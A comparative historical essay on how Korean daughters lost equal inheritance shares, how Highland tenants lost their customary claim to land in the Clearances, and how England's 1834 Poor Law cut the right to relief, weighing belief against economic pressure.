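In Kim's account, the law giving daughters an equal share was "gradually sidelined" as Neo-Confucian ideas spread. No king abolished it, and in 1821 the scholar Chŏng Yak-yong was still complaining about it in a handbook for magistrates. He called equal division a bad law and blamed it for ruining great families within two or three generations. He advised magistrates to ignore the law when elite families came to court but to apply it to families with little property.

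Chŏng mainly worried that eldest sons received too little to pay for the rites, and he said this while discussing how to deal with the many lawsuits over slaves. So even in 1821 some heirs were probably still using the law against their relatives. But daughters of elite families had by then gone without equal shares for a century or more, and they could seldom enforce their written right to them.

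The procedure for dividing an estate worked against daughters because the ritual heir, who gained most from reducing their share, divided it after three years of mourning. A daughter who objected could go to the magistrate, but magistrates had no consistent rules for such disputes and routinely dismissed them as outside the law. The government was too weak to administer the countryside without help from its leading families, the same families that were disinheriting their daughters.

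The thesis *Property and subjectivity* argues that women had explicit property rights for most of the Chosŏn period. It relies on the legal code and the royal annals, which are good evidence of what the law allowed. The documents recording how families divided their estates are better evidence of what daughters received, and they suggest that daughters lost their equal share much earlier.

The written right disappeared only after Japan annexed Korea in 1910. A 1912 ordinance required colonial courts to decide Koreans' inheritance cases by Korean custom, so the code no longer protected daughters from the unequal division that families had come to practice. In 1924 the High Court ruled that by custom a married daughter who belonged to another household was not an heir. In 1933 it held that sons and daughters inherited from their mother, whichever household they belonged to.

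Kim notes that Japanese judges tended to mistake the elite's Confucian practices for the customs of all Koreans, and that married daughters often received property. The courts may therefore have taken away a right that some ordinary families still respected. Koreans also disagreed among themselves about inheritance. Lim (2019), in *Arguing for Daughters' Inheritance Rights*, describes a colonial plan to let families adopt a son-in-law as heir. Many Korean women welcomed the plan, but it also provoked a backlash.

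### Why families stopped dividing equally

Confucian ritual is the most obvious explanation for why daughters lost their equal share, but it doesn't easily explain the timing. If only a son could continue the family line and serve its ancestors, families had little reason to give a daughter the property that paid for the rites. Yet some elite families were still dividing their estates almost equally 240 years after the dynasty adopted Neo-Confucianism in 1392. Even the sisters of Yulgok, one of the country's most famous Confucian thinkers, took part in the division of their family's property.

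The delay shows that official doctrine alone was not enough to end daughters' equal shares, though a later change in what families believed could still have contributed. Deuchler finds that around 1500 the elite still had little sense of belonging to a male line. A century later, some educated landowners had begun to follow *Family Rituals* at home, and daughters lost their shares as the practice spread.

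Deuchler also gives economic pressure a large role. In the 16th century many officials moved to the countryside, where there was still plenty of land to clear. Korea's population grew as the country recovered from the Japanese invasions of 1592 to 1598, and land became scarce in the 17th century. Dividing every estate among all the children left holdings too fragmented to farm well, so families cut daughters' shares. Deuchler says that fathers often regretted this and used arguments from *Family Rituals* to justify what economic pressure had led them to do.

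However, excluding daughters would not have made the average farm larger. Suppose every family has 40 fields, two sons and two daughters, and every child marries into a similar family. The table shows how many fields each son and his wife would have between them.

| | Wife's family gives daughters equal shares | Wife's family gives daughters nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's family gives daughters equal shares | 20 | 10 |
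| Husband's family gives daughters nothing | 30 | 20 |

If all families exclude their daughters, each couple has 20 fields, as before, though the fields may be closer together because they all come from the husband's side. But each son's household gets 30 fields if his family excludes its daughters before the others do, and 10 if his family still treats them equally after the others have stopped. Even a father who disliked the practice would have had a strong reason to follow it once it had begun to spread.

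The same calculation would work if families had excluded sons instead of daughters, so something else must have decided which children lost. Ritual may have mattered, as may where couples lived. Choi stresses that couples had long lived with the wife's family, which made married daughters and their husbands important members of it. By the time families were cutting daughters' shares, most brides moved to their husbands' homes. They could no longer easily take turns at their birth family's rites, and any land they inherited would benefit another household.

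The change in residence was itself partly due to Confucian belief, though, because the reformers had pressed brides to live with their husbands' families. Deuchler also thinks women's property had been the main reason couples lived with the wife's parents. A daughter who expected less land would have had less to offer a husband who moved in. Smaller inheritances for daughters and the move to the husband's home could therefore have encouraged each other.

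Younger sons, like daughters, gave up land and slaves to the ritual heir. They also resented standing by while he performed the ceremonies, and took little interest in the new rites. The rites could not succeed without their cooperation, so from the late 16th century leaders of descent groups began forming a new association, the munjung, in which all the men descended from a chosen ancestor had equal standing. Many munjung later became rich and powerful. They did not admit the men's sisters, who had married into other families and now served those families' ancestors.

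When people were scarce, Korean daughters were valuable to their parents' households because they could bring in husbands to work the land. They had less leverage once land was scarce and they lived elsewhere. The high land-labour ratio had probably helped daughters, and its fall probably hurt them, whereas in Eastern Europe a high ratio gave lords a reason to bind peasants.

### Could historians separate belief from economic pressure?

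One test would be to compare daughters' shares of land with their shares of slaves. Dividing an estate's land can make it harder to farm, but dividing its slaves leaves the fields the same size. If families mainly worried about splitting up land, they should have cut daughters' shares of land first and kept giving them slaves. If they thought daughters had no claim to the ancestors' property, they should have cut both shares together.

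Comparing families would also help separate the economic explanation from the religious one. If the cause was economic, daughters should have lost their shares earlier in crowded districts, whatever their fathers believed. If it was religious, they should have lost them first in families that had adopted *Family Rituals*, even where land was still plentiful. Poor families with tiny plots and no costly ceremonies would be especially informative, since they had a strong economic motive to cut daughters' shares and a weak ritual one.

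The surviving records are poorly suited to these tests. Most come from elite families and deal with slaves, and 80 documents spread over several centuries are too few to compare by district, wealth and religious practice at once. Some fathers wrote down their reasons, but a father who needed the land for his sons might well have said he was thinking of his ancestors. Most plausibly, scarce land explains why equal division broke down in the 17th century, and ritual and residence explain why daughters bore most of the loss.

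The evidence from China is also inconclusive. Bernhardt's *The Inheritance Rights of Daughters* discusses a collection of 473 court judgments from the Southern Song dynasty (1127–1279). Several suggest that a daughter was entitled to half as much as a son, and to more if her father's household had died out. Historians disagree about whether this was ever a general rule. In later centuries sons divided the property equally, and a daughter could usually expect no more than a dowry.

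The historian Bettine Birge has traced how Chinese women's property rights narrowed between the Song and the Ming, which came to power in 1368. War, Mongol rule and Confucian reform coincided in that period, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. Korea's change of dynasty in 1392 was less disruptive. Deuchler finds that much of the ruling class survived it and that the economy and population changed little. This makes it easier to see that adopting Confucianism had little immediate effect on daughters' shares.

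China and Korea also applied the same Confucian teachings differently. Chinese families never tried to give everything to the eldest son, and they generally ignored the rules in *Family Rituals* that did not suit them. Confucian texts gave Korean families a reason to favour the eldest son but did not require it.

### Equal shares again

South Korea's Civil Code of 1958 again gave daughters a definite but small share. An unmarried daughter received half as much as a son, and a married daughter a quarter as much (Moon and Choe, 2023, *Korean Family Law Revisited*). The son who became head of the household received an extra 50 percent. The successive laws divide an estate among two sons and two daughters with no surviving parent as follows, in rounded percentages.

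| | Code of 1485 | Civil Code of 1958 | Since 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder son, as ritual heir or household head | 29 | 46 | 25 |
| Younger son | 24 | 31 | 25 |
| Unmarried daughter | 24 | 15 | 25 |
| Married daughter | 24 | 8 | 25 |

A father could leave daughters even less by making a will. *Will and the Legal Reserve of Inheritance in Korean Law* (2022) points out that between 1960, when the code took effect, and 1977, people could leave their property to anyone. A reform that year guaranteed heirs a minimum share.

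That reform was a partial victory for women's organisations, which had formed a national association in 1973 to change family law. Confucian conservatives set up a rival committee in 1975, and parliament removed most of the proposals. Campaigners tried again in the 1980s, and a revision passed in 1990 made sons' and daughters' shares equal from January 1991. It followed three decades of intensive lobbying, according to Rosa Kim's *The Legacy of Institutionalized Gender Inequality in South Korea*.

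Unlike 17th-century daughters, these campaigners could vote, organise nationally and appeal to a constitution that promised equality between the sexes. Deuchler emphasises the influence of Western ideas about individual rights. Industrialisation may have helped too, because a family that lived on wages had less to lose from dividing its farmland. Both beliefs and leverage had changed by the time the right returned, so its return does not show which mattered more.

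The new law did not immediately change what women could claim. A 1991 survey cited in UNHCR's *Korea (South): Revisions to the Family Law in 1991* found that very few Korean women knew about it. The male-centred system of household heads lasted until 2008, after parliament voted in 2005 to abolish it. According to Deuchler, women have also regained full membership in lineages and the right to perform ancestral rites. But property set aside for those rites still passes to the person who performs them, outside the ordinary rules of inheritance, and the Constitutional Court upheld this exception in 2008.

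Most elite families stopped giving daughters equal shares between about 1650 and 1750, so the loss lasted roughly 240 to 340 years, although the written right was missing for less than 80 years.

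## How Highland tenants lost their hold on the land

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands stopped honouring tenants' claim to the land, which the law had never recognised, whereas Korean families stopped honouring a right that daughters still had in law. The landlords evicted large numbers of tenants, mostly between 1750 and 1860, in what became known as the Highland Clearances. One definition covers only 19th-century evictions to make room for sheep, but Houston (1986) thinks that both the period and the reason may be too narrow.

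### A claim the law did not recognise

Clan members expected to stay on clan land as long as they paid their rent and gave the chief the service they owed him. Gaelic speakers called this claim dùthchas, a word that could also mean a person's birthplace or inherited character. Chiefs usually let large areas to relatives and other gentry, known as tacksmen, who sublet them to small farmers. Few of these farmers had a written lease.

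Under Scots law the land belonged to the chief, who normally held it by Crown charter. Dziadowiec (2025), in *Dùthchas*, compares dùthchas, the Gaelic claim to land, with udal tenure, a Norse form of landholding that Scots law does recognise in Orkney and Shetland. Udal rights had written records going back centuries and belonged to individuals who had inherited a particular holding, whereas dùthchas had no written law behind it, and the chief, the tacksmen and the ordinary tenants could all have a claim to the same land. Nobody appears ever to have won back land in court by relying on dùthchas.

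The age of the tenants' version of the claim is uncertain. Dziadowiec collected uses of the word dùthchas in Gaelic poetry from 1640 to 1900. In the 17th and 18th centuries, poets mainly used it in praise of chiefs and clan gentry, to remind them of what their people expected. Poets did not commonly describe it as a right that tenants had independently of the chief until the 19th century. Many historians repeat a rule that a family gained the right after three generations on the same land, but Dziadowiec checked their references and found no convincing evidence for it.

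Tenants were already making this claim before they lost their land. Travellers in the 1770s and in 1805 reported that Highland peasants considered their right to the family farm inviolable. In 18th-century Badenoch, an estate let William Mackintosh keep his farm despite large arrears because he had "a great Passion" for it as his dùthchas. Most such records concern the clan gentry, so the poorest tenants may have been less secure.

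### Soldiers and seaweed

Chiefs had respected the claim partly because they needed fighting men. The Scottish government did not keep order in much of the Highlands, so a chief's safety depended on how many men he could call on to fight, and he gave them land in return. This need declined as royal control grew in the 17th century, but it revived with civil war and then with the Jacobite risings, which tried to restore the exiled Stuart kings. The need ended after the government's army defeated the last rising at Culloden in April 1746. Parliament then abolished the private courts in which chiefs had judged their own people.

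Some landlords had put rent before loyalty well before the Battle of Culloden in 1746. The dukes of Argyll began auctioning leases in Kintyre in the 1710s and extended the practice to all their land after 1737. Many others waited for decades after the battle because their tenants were still useful, now as recruits for the British army. By one estimate, which may be too high, the Highlands had supplied 74,000 men for regular and volunteer units by the time of the Napoleonic Wars, from a population of about 300,000.

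On the west coast and in the Hebrides, landlords also needed many people to make kelp. Workers cut seaweed at low tide, dried it and burnt it to produce an alkali for making soap and glass. Production grew from the 1730s until 1810. Landlords moved tenants onto crofts, smallholdings that often couldn't support a family without other work.

Electric Scotland's *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands* reproduces an 1805 book by Lord Selkirk, who defended Highlanders' freedom to emigrate. According to Selkirk, many landlords had accepted less than half the market rent for years to keep people on their estates. He thought this was usually a mistake, even for landlords whose estates produced kelp. Kelp-making lasted only a few weeks a year, and a landlord who paid full wages for it and charged full rents would probably have made more money. The strongest opponents of emigration were tacksmen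 and other employers, who gained from cheap labour while the landlord bore the cost of the low rents.

The Highland Society, which Selkirk regarded as an advocate for the landowners, pressed the government to regulate emigrant ships. In 1803 Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act, which set minimum space and food for each passenger, and the price of a crossing rose steeply. The Society said it wanted to protect passengers and reported that 53 people had died on one ship in 1801. In *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*, Selkirk objected that the Society had never named the ship. He calculated that the Act gave emigrants nearly twice as much space as the government gave its soldiers at sea. The Act also required 3 pounds of meat a week for each passenger, including infants, although one survey had found that some Highland farming families ate less than 5 pounds in a year.

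Selkirk expected the higher fares to stop only a few people from leaving, since most could pay them by selling their livestock. The Act was far milder than the Russian ban on peasant movement, but many of its supporters had the same motive of keeping cheap workers from leaving.

### Sheep in Sutherland

On much of the mainland, sheep had already become more profitable than tenants. Wool prices had risen faster than those of other goods since the 1780s, and a large sheep farm needed only a few shepherds. The most profitable breed, the Cheviot, had to spend the winter on low ground, usually where tenants grew their crops. Sheep and tenants therefore could not easily share a valley.

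The Countess of Sutherland owned much of Sutherland, and in 1803 her husband inherited one of the largest fortunes in Britain. Many of the estate's leases ran out in 1807. That year the estate let its first big sheep farm, at Lairg, and removed about 300 people. Tindley (2025), in *Atkinson & Marshall*, estimates that the estate removed around 15,000 people between 1806 and 1821.

Atkinson and Marshall were Northumbrian farmers who rented land from the estate but never lived there. They paid £1,500 a year for one farm and invested at least £20,000 in breeding flocks. When local people stole sheep, the farmers threatened to sue the estate unless it paid for more protection. The new tenants had a contract that a court would enforce, and Tindley finds that the estate also had to meet such demands to justify what it had already spent.

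The estate at first wanted to keep the people it removed, so it offered them plots of about two acres on the coast. Fairhurst explains in *The Surveys for the Sutherland Clearances 1813-1820* that managers kept the plots small so that the settlers, who knew little about sea fishing, would have to fish. When many of the people from Lairg emigrated instead, the countess was displeased.

Patrick Sellar, one of the estate's managers, took the lease of a sheep farm in Strathnaver in 1814 and then evicted the people living on it. In *A moral economy of the land*, Healey (2024) retells the testimony of Angus Mackay, who was 11 at the time. A neighbour woke him with the news that Sellar was burning houses, and he nearly drowned trying to cross the river with his three-year-old brother on his back. A court tried Sellar for arson and culpable homicide in 1816 and acquitted him. When tenants resisted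 removal elsewhere on the estate in 1813 and 1821, the authorities sent soldiers.

Healey writes that many more people fled Sutherland than moved to the coast, but the estate's figures for the 1819 evictions suggest otherwise. In those figures, 68 percent of the tenants took other land on the estate and only 2 percent emigrated, while 73 percent of subtenants and squatters resettled on the coast. But the estate had an interest in showing that resettlement worked, and it did not count people who moved to the coast and left later.

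The change in the estate's income was still visible in 1883, when The Times published official figures for the parish of Farr, which includes much of Strathnaver. The figures group crofters with cottars, who had even less land and usually no lease.

| Tenants in Farr | Number | Total yearly rent | Average rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large farmers | 7 | £5,810 | £830 |
| Crofters and cottars | 293 | £682 | £2.33 |
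| Shooting tenants | 4 | £2,500 | £625 |
| Fishing tenants | 6 | £1,095 | £183 |

Four shooting tenants paid more than three times as much rent as 293 crofters and cottars combined. The owner could have lost all 293 and kept over 90 percent of the rent. These small tenants paid so little partly because the clearances had left them with little land, so the figures don't show what they would have paid for the valleys.

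### From keeping people to shipping them out

The kelp industry declined after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. Cheaper and better alkali came in from Spain, the government cut the import duty, and manufacturers learned to make alkali from salt. The price of kelp in Liverpool fell from £9 a ton in 1823 to about £3.67 in 1828. Electric Scotland reports an 1828 estimate that 50,000 people had lost work, though other estimates are between 25,000 and 40,000.

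The tenants had become expensive to keep. Clanranald spent £3,353 on meal for the tenants on his Uist estate in 1812 and over £6,000 more between 1815 and 1818. Sheep farmers paid higher rents and didn't need the landlord to feed them in bad years. Wool prices fell sharply after 1818, but sheep still earned landlords more than crofters without kelp did.

Landlords then changed their minds about emigration. Parliament repealed the Passenger Vessels Act in 1827, and in 1841 a Commons committee concluded that the crofting parishes had 45,000 to 60,000 too many people. Potato blight reached the Highlands in 1846, and over the next ten years landlords paid for almost 11,000 people to emigrate. Some of these tenants were so far behind on rent that their only choices were emigration or eviction. Landlords no longer had a reason to hold on to workers, as Domar predicted for places where labour becomes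 cheap.

### Greed, debt or too many people?

In a best-selling 1963 book, John Prebble blamed the clearances on chiefs who betrayed their own people. Academic historians have since given more weight to poverty, population growth and debt.

The Highlands were poor before the clearances. *Eighteenth Century Highland Landlords and the Poverty Problem* (1921) describes many people as close to destitution in the late 18th century, and finds that the population grew fastest where poverty was worst. In parts of Strathnaver, according to Fairhurst, a small tenant had only about four acres of crops and pasture, plus any share of the hill grazing. The population of the Western Isles rose by 80 percent between 1755 and 1821. Many families would probably have had to leave eventually, even if landlords had not tried to remove them.

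Landlords had helped to create the overcrowding. While kelp paid well, they discouraged emigration, and families divided their crofts among more and more people. In the more prosperous south and east Highlands, where farms still employed labourers and people could more easily find work in the Lowlands, the population grew only slightly between 1755 and 1841.

Debt made it harder for many landlords to accept low rents. By the end of the 1850s, more than two-thirds of Highland estates had changed hands. Most buyers came from outside the region and did not feel bound by dùthchas. The trustees of a bankrupt estate had a legal duty to put creditors first. Some landlords, including Norman MacLeod of MacLeod, went bankrupt after spending heavily to feed their tenants in the potato famine, so the landlords who felt most obliged to their tenants could be the ones who lost their estates. However, debt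 cannot explain the Sutherland clearances, because the estate's owners had a vast income from England.

Famine explains the later removals better than the earlier ones. The Sutherland evictions began about ten years before the bad harvests of 1816 and 1817. By the late 1840s, though, the government was telling landlords that they had to feed destitute tenants, and landlords feared that a new poor law would make this duty permanent. Because tenants might gain a stronger claim on their landlords' resources, landlords had another reason to pay for them to leave.

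Many of those responsible thought the clearances were good for the tenants. Electric Scotland's *The History of the Highland Clearances* reprints an 1820 defence in which James Loch, who ran the Sutherland estate, complained that no people in Europe had done more to obstruct their own improvement. Sellar and others also thought Gaels were an inferior race. Such views made eviction easier to justify, but landlords had valued the same people as workers and soldiers for decades. The idea that the Highlands had a surplus population spread mainly after 1815, when demand for both had fallen, so opinion seems to have followed economic interest. Higher rents from sheep best explain why the clearances began, while debt and famine help explain why they later became harsher.

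### How crofters gained security of tenure

Tenants had resisted from the start, usually without success. In 1792 protesters in Ross-shire drove more than 6,000 sheep off the land before soldiers arrived and arrested the leaders. Troops intervened at least ten times during the clearances.

In the early 1880s crofters on Skye stopped paying rent and occupied land. Some assaulted officers who came to serve eviction notices, and the arrest of five men from the Braes district led to a fight with police in April 1882. According to ScotlandsPeople, the government then appointed a commission under Lord Napier, which toured the Highlands in 1883 and heard 775 people. One of them, the Reverend John Mctavish, argued in testimony published as *Inverness, 12 October 1883* that the Crown should never have given chiefs land that belonged to their clans. He asked that people who paid their rent be secure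 in their holdings.

The commission reported in April 1884 and offered much less than that. Crofters paying at least £6 a year could apply for an official lease if they agreed to improve their land. For those who paid less, including many crofters in Farr, the commission proposed only some protection from sudden eviction. It declined to copy the "Three F's" of the 1881 Irish settlement: fair rent, fixity of tenure and free sale. According to High Life Highland, none of the parties was satisfied.

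The protests continued, and in November 1884 the government sent gunboats and hundreds of marines to the Hebrides (*The Hebridean Land Revolt*, 2018). That month, the Duke of Argyll told the House of Lords that the Home Secretary had asked Highland landowners to state publicly what they would do to help (Hansard, *HL Deb 21 November 1884 vol 294 cc86-120*). Parliament was also extending the vote to most male householders in the countryside, including many crofters. In the 1885 election, the new Crofters' Party won five seats.

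The Crofters Holdings Act of 1886 gave crofters security of tenure, the right to pass on their holdings, fair rents and compensation for improvements, but only in seven Highland and island counties, according to the Scottish Government's *The land of Scotland and the common good*. Hebridean Connections' *Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act, 1886* adds that the Act set up a land court to settle disputes and followed the Irish Land Acts in many respects. Crofters now had a written right that a court would enforce, which dùthchas had never given them.

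But the Act did not return the cleared valleys or give cottars security of tenure. Hebridean Connections' *Napier Royal Commission of Inquiry* describes land raids that continued for decades in Lewis, where there was still too little land.

### What made the government act

The crofters won security, but not because landlords needed their work again. Their rents gave them little leverage either, at least in Sutherland. If every crofter and cottar in Farr had refused to pay, the parish's landowners would have lost less than 7 percent of their rents.

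Disorder probably forced the inquiry, since the government appointed the commission before most crofters could vote. But disorder can't be the whole explanation, because earlier protests had brought soldiers and no new rights. By the 1880s crofters had support far beyond their own villages. ScotlandsPeople credits the land law reform associations founded in 1882 and 1883 with putting crofters in touch with radical politicians. Cameron, in *Perceptions of the Scottish Highlands in the 1880s*, argues that such organisations also gave Highlanders more influence over how outsiders saw the region. The government had already made large concessions to Irish tenants, so it had a model to copy and a warning of how far unrest could spread.

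Wider voting rights probably helped crofters get better terms. In 1884 the commission rejected the Irish settlement and offered secure leases only to better-off crofters. Two years later, after one election under the wider franchise, Parliament granted fair rents and security of tenure to crofters generally. The Irish example and continuing unrest also encouraged this change, so it is hard to tell how much was due to the five new members of Parliament.

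The old belief in dùthchas helped justify the concession. Lord Salisbury, the Conservative prime minister, defended the Act in 1888 by saying that crofters had once held land under an "old clannish tenure". This tenure, he said, had slipped into the ordinary law of landlord and tenant "entirely to the advantage of the landlord". Tenants had believed much the same during the Sutherland evictions, when they had no vote and hardly any allies in Parliament.

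## How England cut the right to poor relief in 1834

Unlike the Highland tenants, whose claim no court would uphold, England's poor had a right to support that Parliament had written into law in 1601. Local property taxes paid for it. Parliament cut the right back in 1834, after nearly twenty years in which much of the rural south had more farm workers than it could employ year-round.

### What a poor person could claim

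Acts of 1597–98 and 1601 made every parish, the basic unit of local government, support its own poor. Overseers collected a property tax called the poor rate. They had to find work for adults who could work, arrange apprenticeships for poor children, and give money to people too old or ill to work. The economic historian George Boyer thinks Parliament wanted to prevent both starvation and disorder. Real wages had fallen by about 60 percent during the 16th century, and four bad harvests in a row had just caused famine.

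People could claim relief only from the parish where they had a legal settlement, which they could gain by birth, marriage, apprenticeship or long enough employment. From 1662 a parish could send back newcomers who seemed likely to need relief, but from 1795 it could send back only those who applied for it.

If the overseers refused relief, the applicant could appeal to a magistrate, who could order them to pay. Many magistrates were landowners, and Dunkley's *Paternalism, the Magistracy and Poor Relief in England, 1795-1834* describes a belief among the gentry that social order depended on obligations between ranks. Lorie Charlesworth describes the poor law as a common law system that included a right to relief, so the claim to relief did not rest on the gentry's goodwill alone.

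The right to poor relief had conditions. In *Social Discipline and the Refusal of Poor Relief*, the historian Jonathan Healey studied 182 appeals in which Lancashire townships asked to stop or reduce somebody's relief, mostly between 1650 and 1730. He concluded that relief was a strong means of making people work but a weak means of controlling their other behaviour.

### How relief came to supplement wages

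In the 17th century most recipients of relief were elderly people, orphans, or widows with young children. By 1820 nearly two-thirds of recipients in the south and east were male, up from about a third in 1760, and many were of working age. Farm labourers' real wages in fifteen southern grain-growing counties had fallen by 19 percent between 1767–70 and 1795. Their wives and children were also losing work as hand spinning declined.

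On 6 May 1795, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire adopted a scale that guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income, based on the price of bread and the size of the family. If the scale guaranteed a family 12 shillings and the father earned 9, the parish would add 3. The family would still have 12 shillings if he found a job that paid 10, because the parish would then add only 2, or if his employer cut his wage to 8, because the parish would then add 4. Such a system could discourage workers from making more effort and employers from paying decent wages.

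According to Boyer, however, parishes usually adopted these scales when food was expensive, as in 1795–96 and 1800–01, and dropped them when prices fell. Relief for the able-bodied also included payments to labourers with four or more young children and to men who had no work in winter.

Farmers had a reason to support the winter payments. Grain farms needed many workers at harvest but few in winter. Farmers who hired labour dominated most rural parish meetings, where people who occupied more property had more votes. They could lay workers off in autumn, let the parish support them, and rehire them when work returned. Shopkeepers, artisans and family farmers paid part of the bill without getting cheap labour. Boyer therefore regards some of the growth in relief as a subsidy to employers. In 1802–03 about 23 percent of people in Sussex received relief, compared with 7 percent in Lancashire,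 where factories offered other work.

### Too many workers and a machine that replaced them

After the wars with France ended in 1815, soldiers returned to villages that already had too little winter work. Threshing by hand, which meant beating grain with a swinging stick to separate it from its husks, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. One landowner near Canterbury said his parish, which had no threshing machines, had 23 barns where at least fifteen men could find work until May.

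Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it spread quickly only after 1810, as it became cheaper and more reliable. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. The gains went mainly to farmers and landowners. Women and boys could operate the machines, so the men who had threshed by hand did not get better jobs.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the riots spread across much of England over the following months. Rioters burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and food, and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of the year. Some sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing", which gave the Swing riots their name. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

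In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had helped cause the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning the machines, added those listed in farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of the others.

Caprettini and Voth used soil type to predict where machines would be, because machines and riots might have had a common cause, and farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, but had not been more prone to unrest before 1830.

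This method implies that one extra machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, while the simple comparison implies fewer than 0.4. The larger figure is hard to believe for a single machine, but each recorded machine probably stands for several others, because the newspapers left out most of them. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which appeared in the advertisements. Light soil could also have led to riots in other ways, for example because wheat farms laid off many men in winter even without machines. The evidence that machines contributed is strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

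The link was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby. Caprettini and Voth regard this result as suggestive, but it fits the idea that workers with better alternatives had less need to fight for their old jobs. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, though Boyer notes that relatively few farm labourers had held common rights.

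### The riots helped other people get the vote

At the time of the riots, at most 3 percent of England's population could vote. The Whigs wanted to give the vote to more property owners and seats to the growing industrial cities, while most Tories opposed any reform. In March 1831 the Whigs' bill passed a House of Commons vote by 302 to 301, and the general election that followed was effectively a referendum on it.

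Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, compared results in all 244 English constituencies with the locations of 2,818 Swing riots. After accounting for earlier Whig support and other local conditions, they found that each extra riot within 10 kilometres raised the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The location of the riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them.

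Aidt and Franck say their basic estimate explains about half of the Whigs' gain. Their figures imply closer to two-fifths, since they calculate that the riots raised the Whig share from 42.9 to 48.1 percent, and the actual share reached 56.6 percent. They also used travel time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began, to predict which constituencies would have riots. This method and others that matched similar constituencies gave estimates two to five times as large as the basic one, enough to explain the whole gain. The travel-time method assumes that no other change in those months affected politics more strongly near Kent. Aidt and Franck admit they cannot entirely rule out such a change.

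The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more owners and tenants of valuable property, but not to farm labourers. This extension fits the theory that elites extend the vote because they fear revolt, but the rioters gained no new rights, unlike the Highland crofters fifty years later. Whigs and Tories agreed that the poor law needed reform, and in 1832 the government appointed a royal commission to investigate it.

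### What the 1834 Act changed

The commission reported in March 1834. Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick, who wrote most of its report, wanted to end relief for able-bodied people and their families outside the workhouse, where people on relief lived and worked under strict rules. They argued that an able-bodied person on relief should be worse off than the lowest-paid independent labourer, a principle known as less eligibility. They reasoned that only people with no alternative would enter the workhouse, so officials would no longer have to judge who was really in need.

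The *Poor Law (Amendment) Act 1834* kept the duty to support the poor and a destitute person's written right to some relief, but it changed who decided what that relief would be. Three national commissioners could group parishes into unions and decide how much help able-bodied people could receive outside a workhouse. If a local official gave more than the rules allowed, the payment was unlawful and the official could not charge it to the parish.

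The Act also took away most of the magistrates' power to order relief. They could still order medical help for sudden and dangerous illness, and support at home for old or infirm people who were wholly unable to work. So able-bodied labourers lost their most useful means of enforcing a claim to relief.

Each union had a board of guardians to run relief. Local taxpayers elected most of its members, and magistrates who lived in the area joined automatically. A taxpayer had one vote for property rated below £200 a year, two from £200, and three from £400, while people too poor to pay the tax had no vote. Property owners also had votes, on an older scale that went up to six, and could vote by proxy. A large owner who also occupied the property could vote in both capacities, with up to nine votes in total.

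Parishes could now also borrow money to help poor people emigrate, much as some Highland landlords later paid for their tenants to leave.

### How much relief fell

Boyer gives the following figures for spending on relief in England and Wales.

| Year | Percentage of GDP | Real spending per person (1803 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1748–50 | 1.0 | 46 |
| 1803 | 2.2 | 100 |
| 1821 | 2.7 | 114 |
| 1831 | 2.0 | 108 |
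| 1841 | 1.1 | 62 |
| 1861 | 0.9 | 60 |
| 1881 | 0.7 | 69 |

Real spending on poor relief per person fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841. By March 1836, when the commissioners were still grouping parishes into unions, it had already fallen by a quarter. The new workhouses therefore cannot explain the whole drop.

Most people on relief never entered a workhouse. In 1841 only about 15 percent of them lived in one. The Victorian Web reports that regulations of 1837 repeated the ban on relief outside workhouses for the able-bodied but made exceptions for sickness, urgent need, widows and some men who had married before 1834. Guardians in some northern towns obstructed the Act. According to The Peel Web, officials who had run the old system argued that a workhouse would house hardly any able-bodied people in a boom and could never hold all those who needed relief in a slump.

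Historians disagree about how far guardians evaded the ban. Karel Williams concluded from national statistics that guardians had ended outdoor relief for able-bodied men by 1850. But Lynn Lees found that in three London parishes and six provincial towns around that year, most working-age men who received help got it outside the workhouse. The national statistics counted people on only two days a year, so they missed many who needed help for a few weeks. Able-bodied people had probably lost a reliable claim to outdoor relief, though many could still get it.

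In the 1870s guardians cut outdoor relief again, this time for every group, including the old. The central board encouraged the cuts, as did the Charity Organisation Society, which argued that easy relief destroyed self-reliance. Parliament passed no new law requiring the cuts. The number of people on outdoor relief fell by a third between 1871 and 1876.

Before 1870 many workers regarded relief as an entitlement, but by the end of the century most saw it as shameful. In York in 1900, 7,230 people lived in severe poverty, but only 3,451 received relief at any time that year. Losing the right seems to have weakened workers' belief in it, whereas an explanation based on belief would predict that the belief weakened first.

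### Did relief cause poverty?

The royal commission argued that relief had created much of the poverty it was supposed to cure, by rewarding idleness and letting employers underpay workers. The Poor Law Commissioners also reported that it raised rents. In one Welsh case from 1827, overseers guaranteed a poor tenant's rent of £1 5s. a year, and several cottage owners admitted that they preferred such tenants to independent labourers. Relief could therefore harm workers who did not receive it, but such cases cannot show that it was the main cause of poverty.

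The historian R. H. Tawney called the report "brilliant, influential and wildly unhistorical". In the 1960s the economist Mark Blaug reversed its argument, arguing that people in the south needed more relief because they had low wages and too little work. Boyer agrees that economic conditions mostly explain the regional differences, but the historian Steven King gives more weight to different local attitudes to welfare.

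The timing mostly supports Blaug. Southern wages had already fallen by 1795, the year of the Speenhamland scale, so the scale cannot have caused that fall. They then stayed roughly flat until 1824, and by 1832 were about 10 percent higher than in 1770. Wages rose faster in the north, and the commission could have argued that southern wages would have done the same without relief, but northern farmers also had to compete with factories for workers. When the commission looked into the Swing riots, it attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment.

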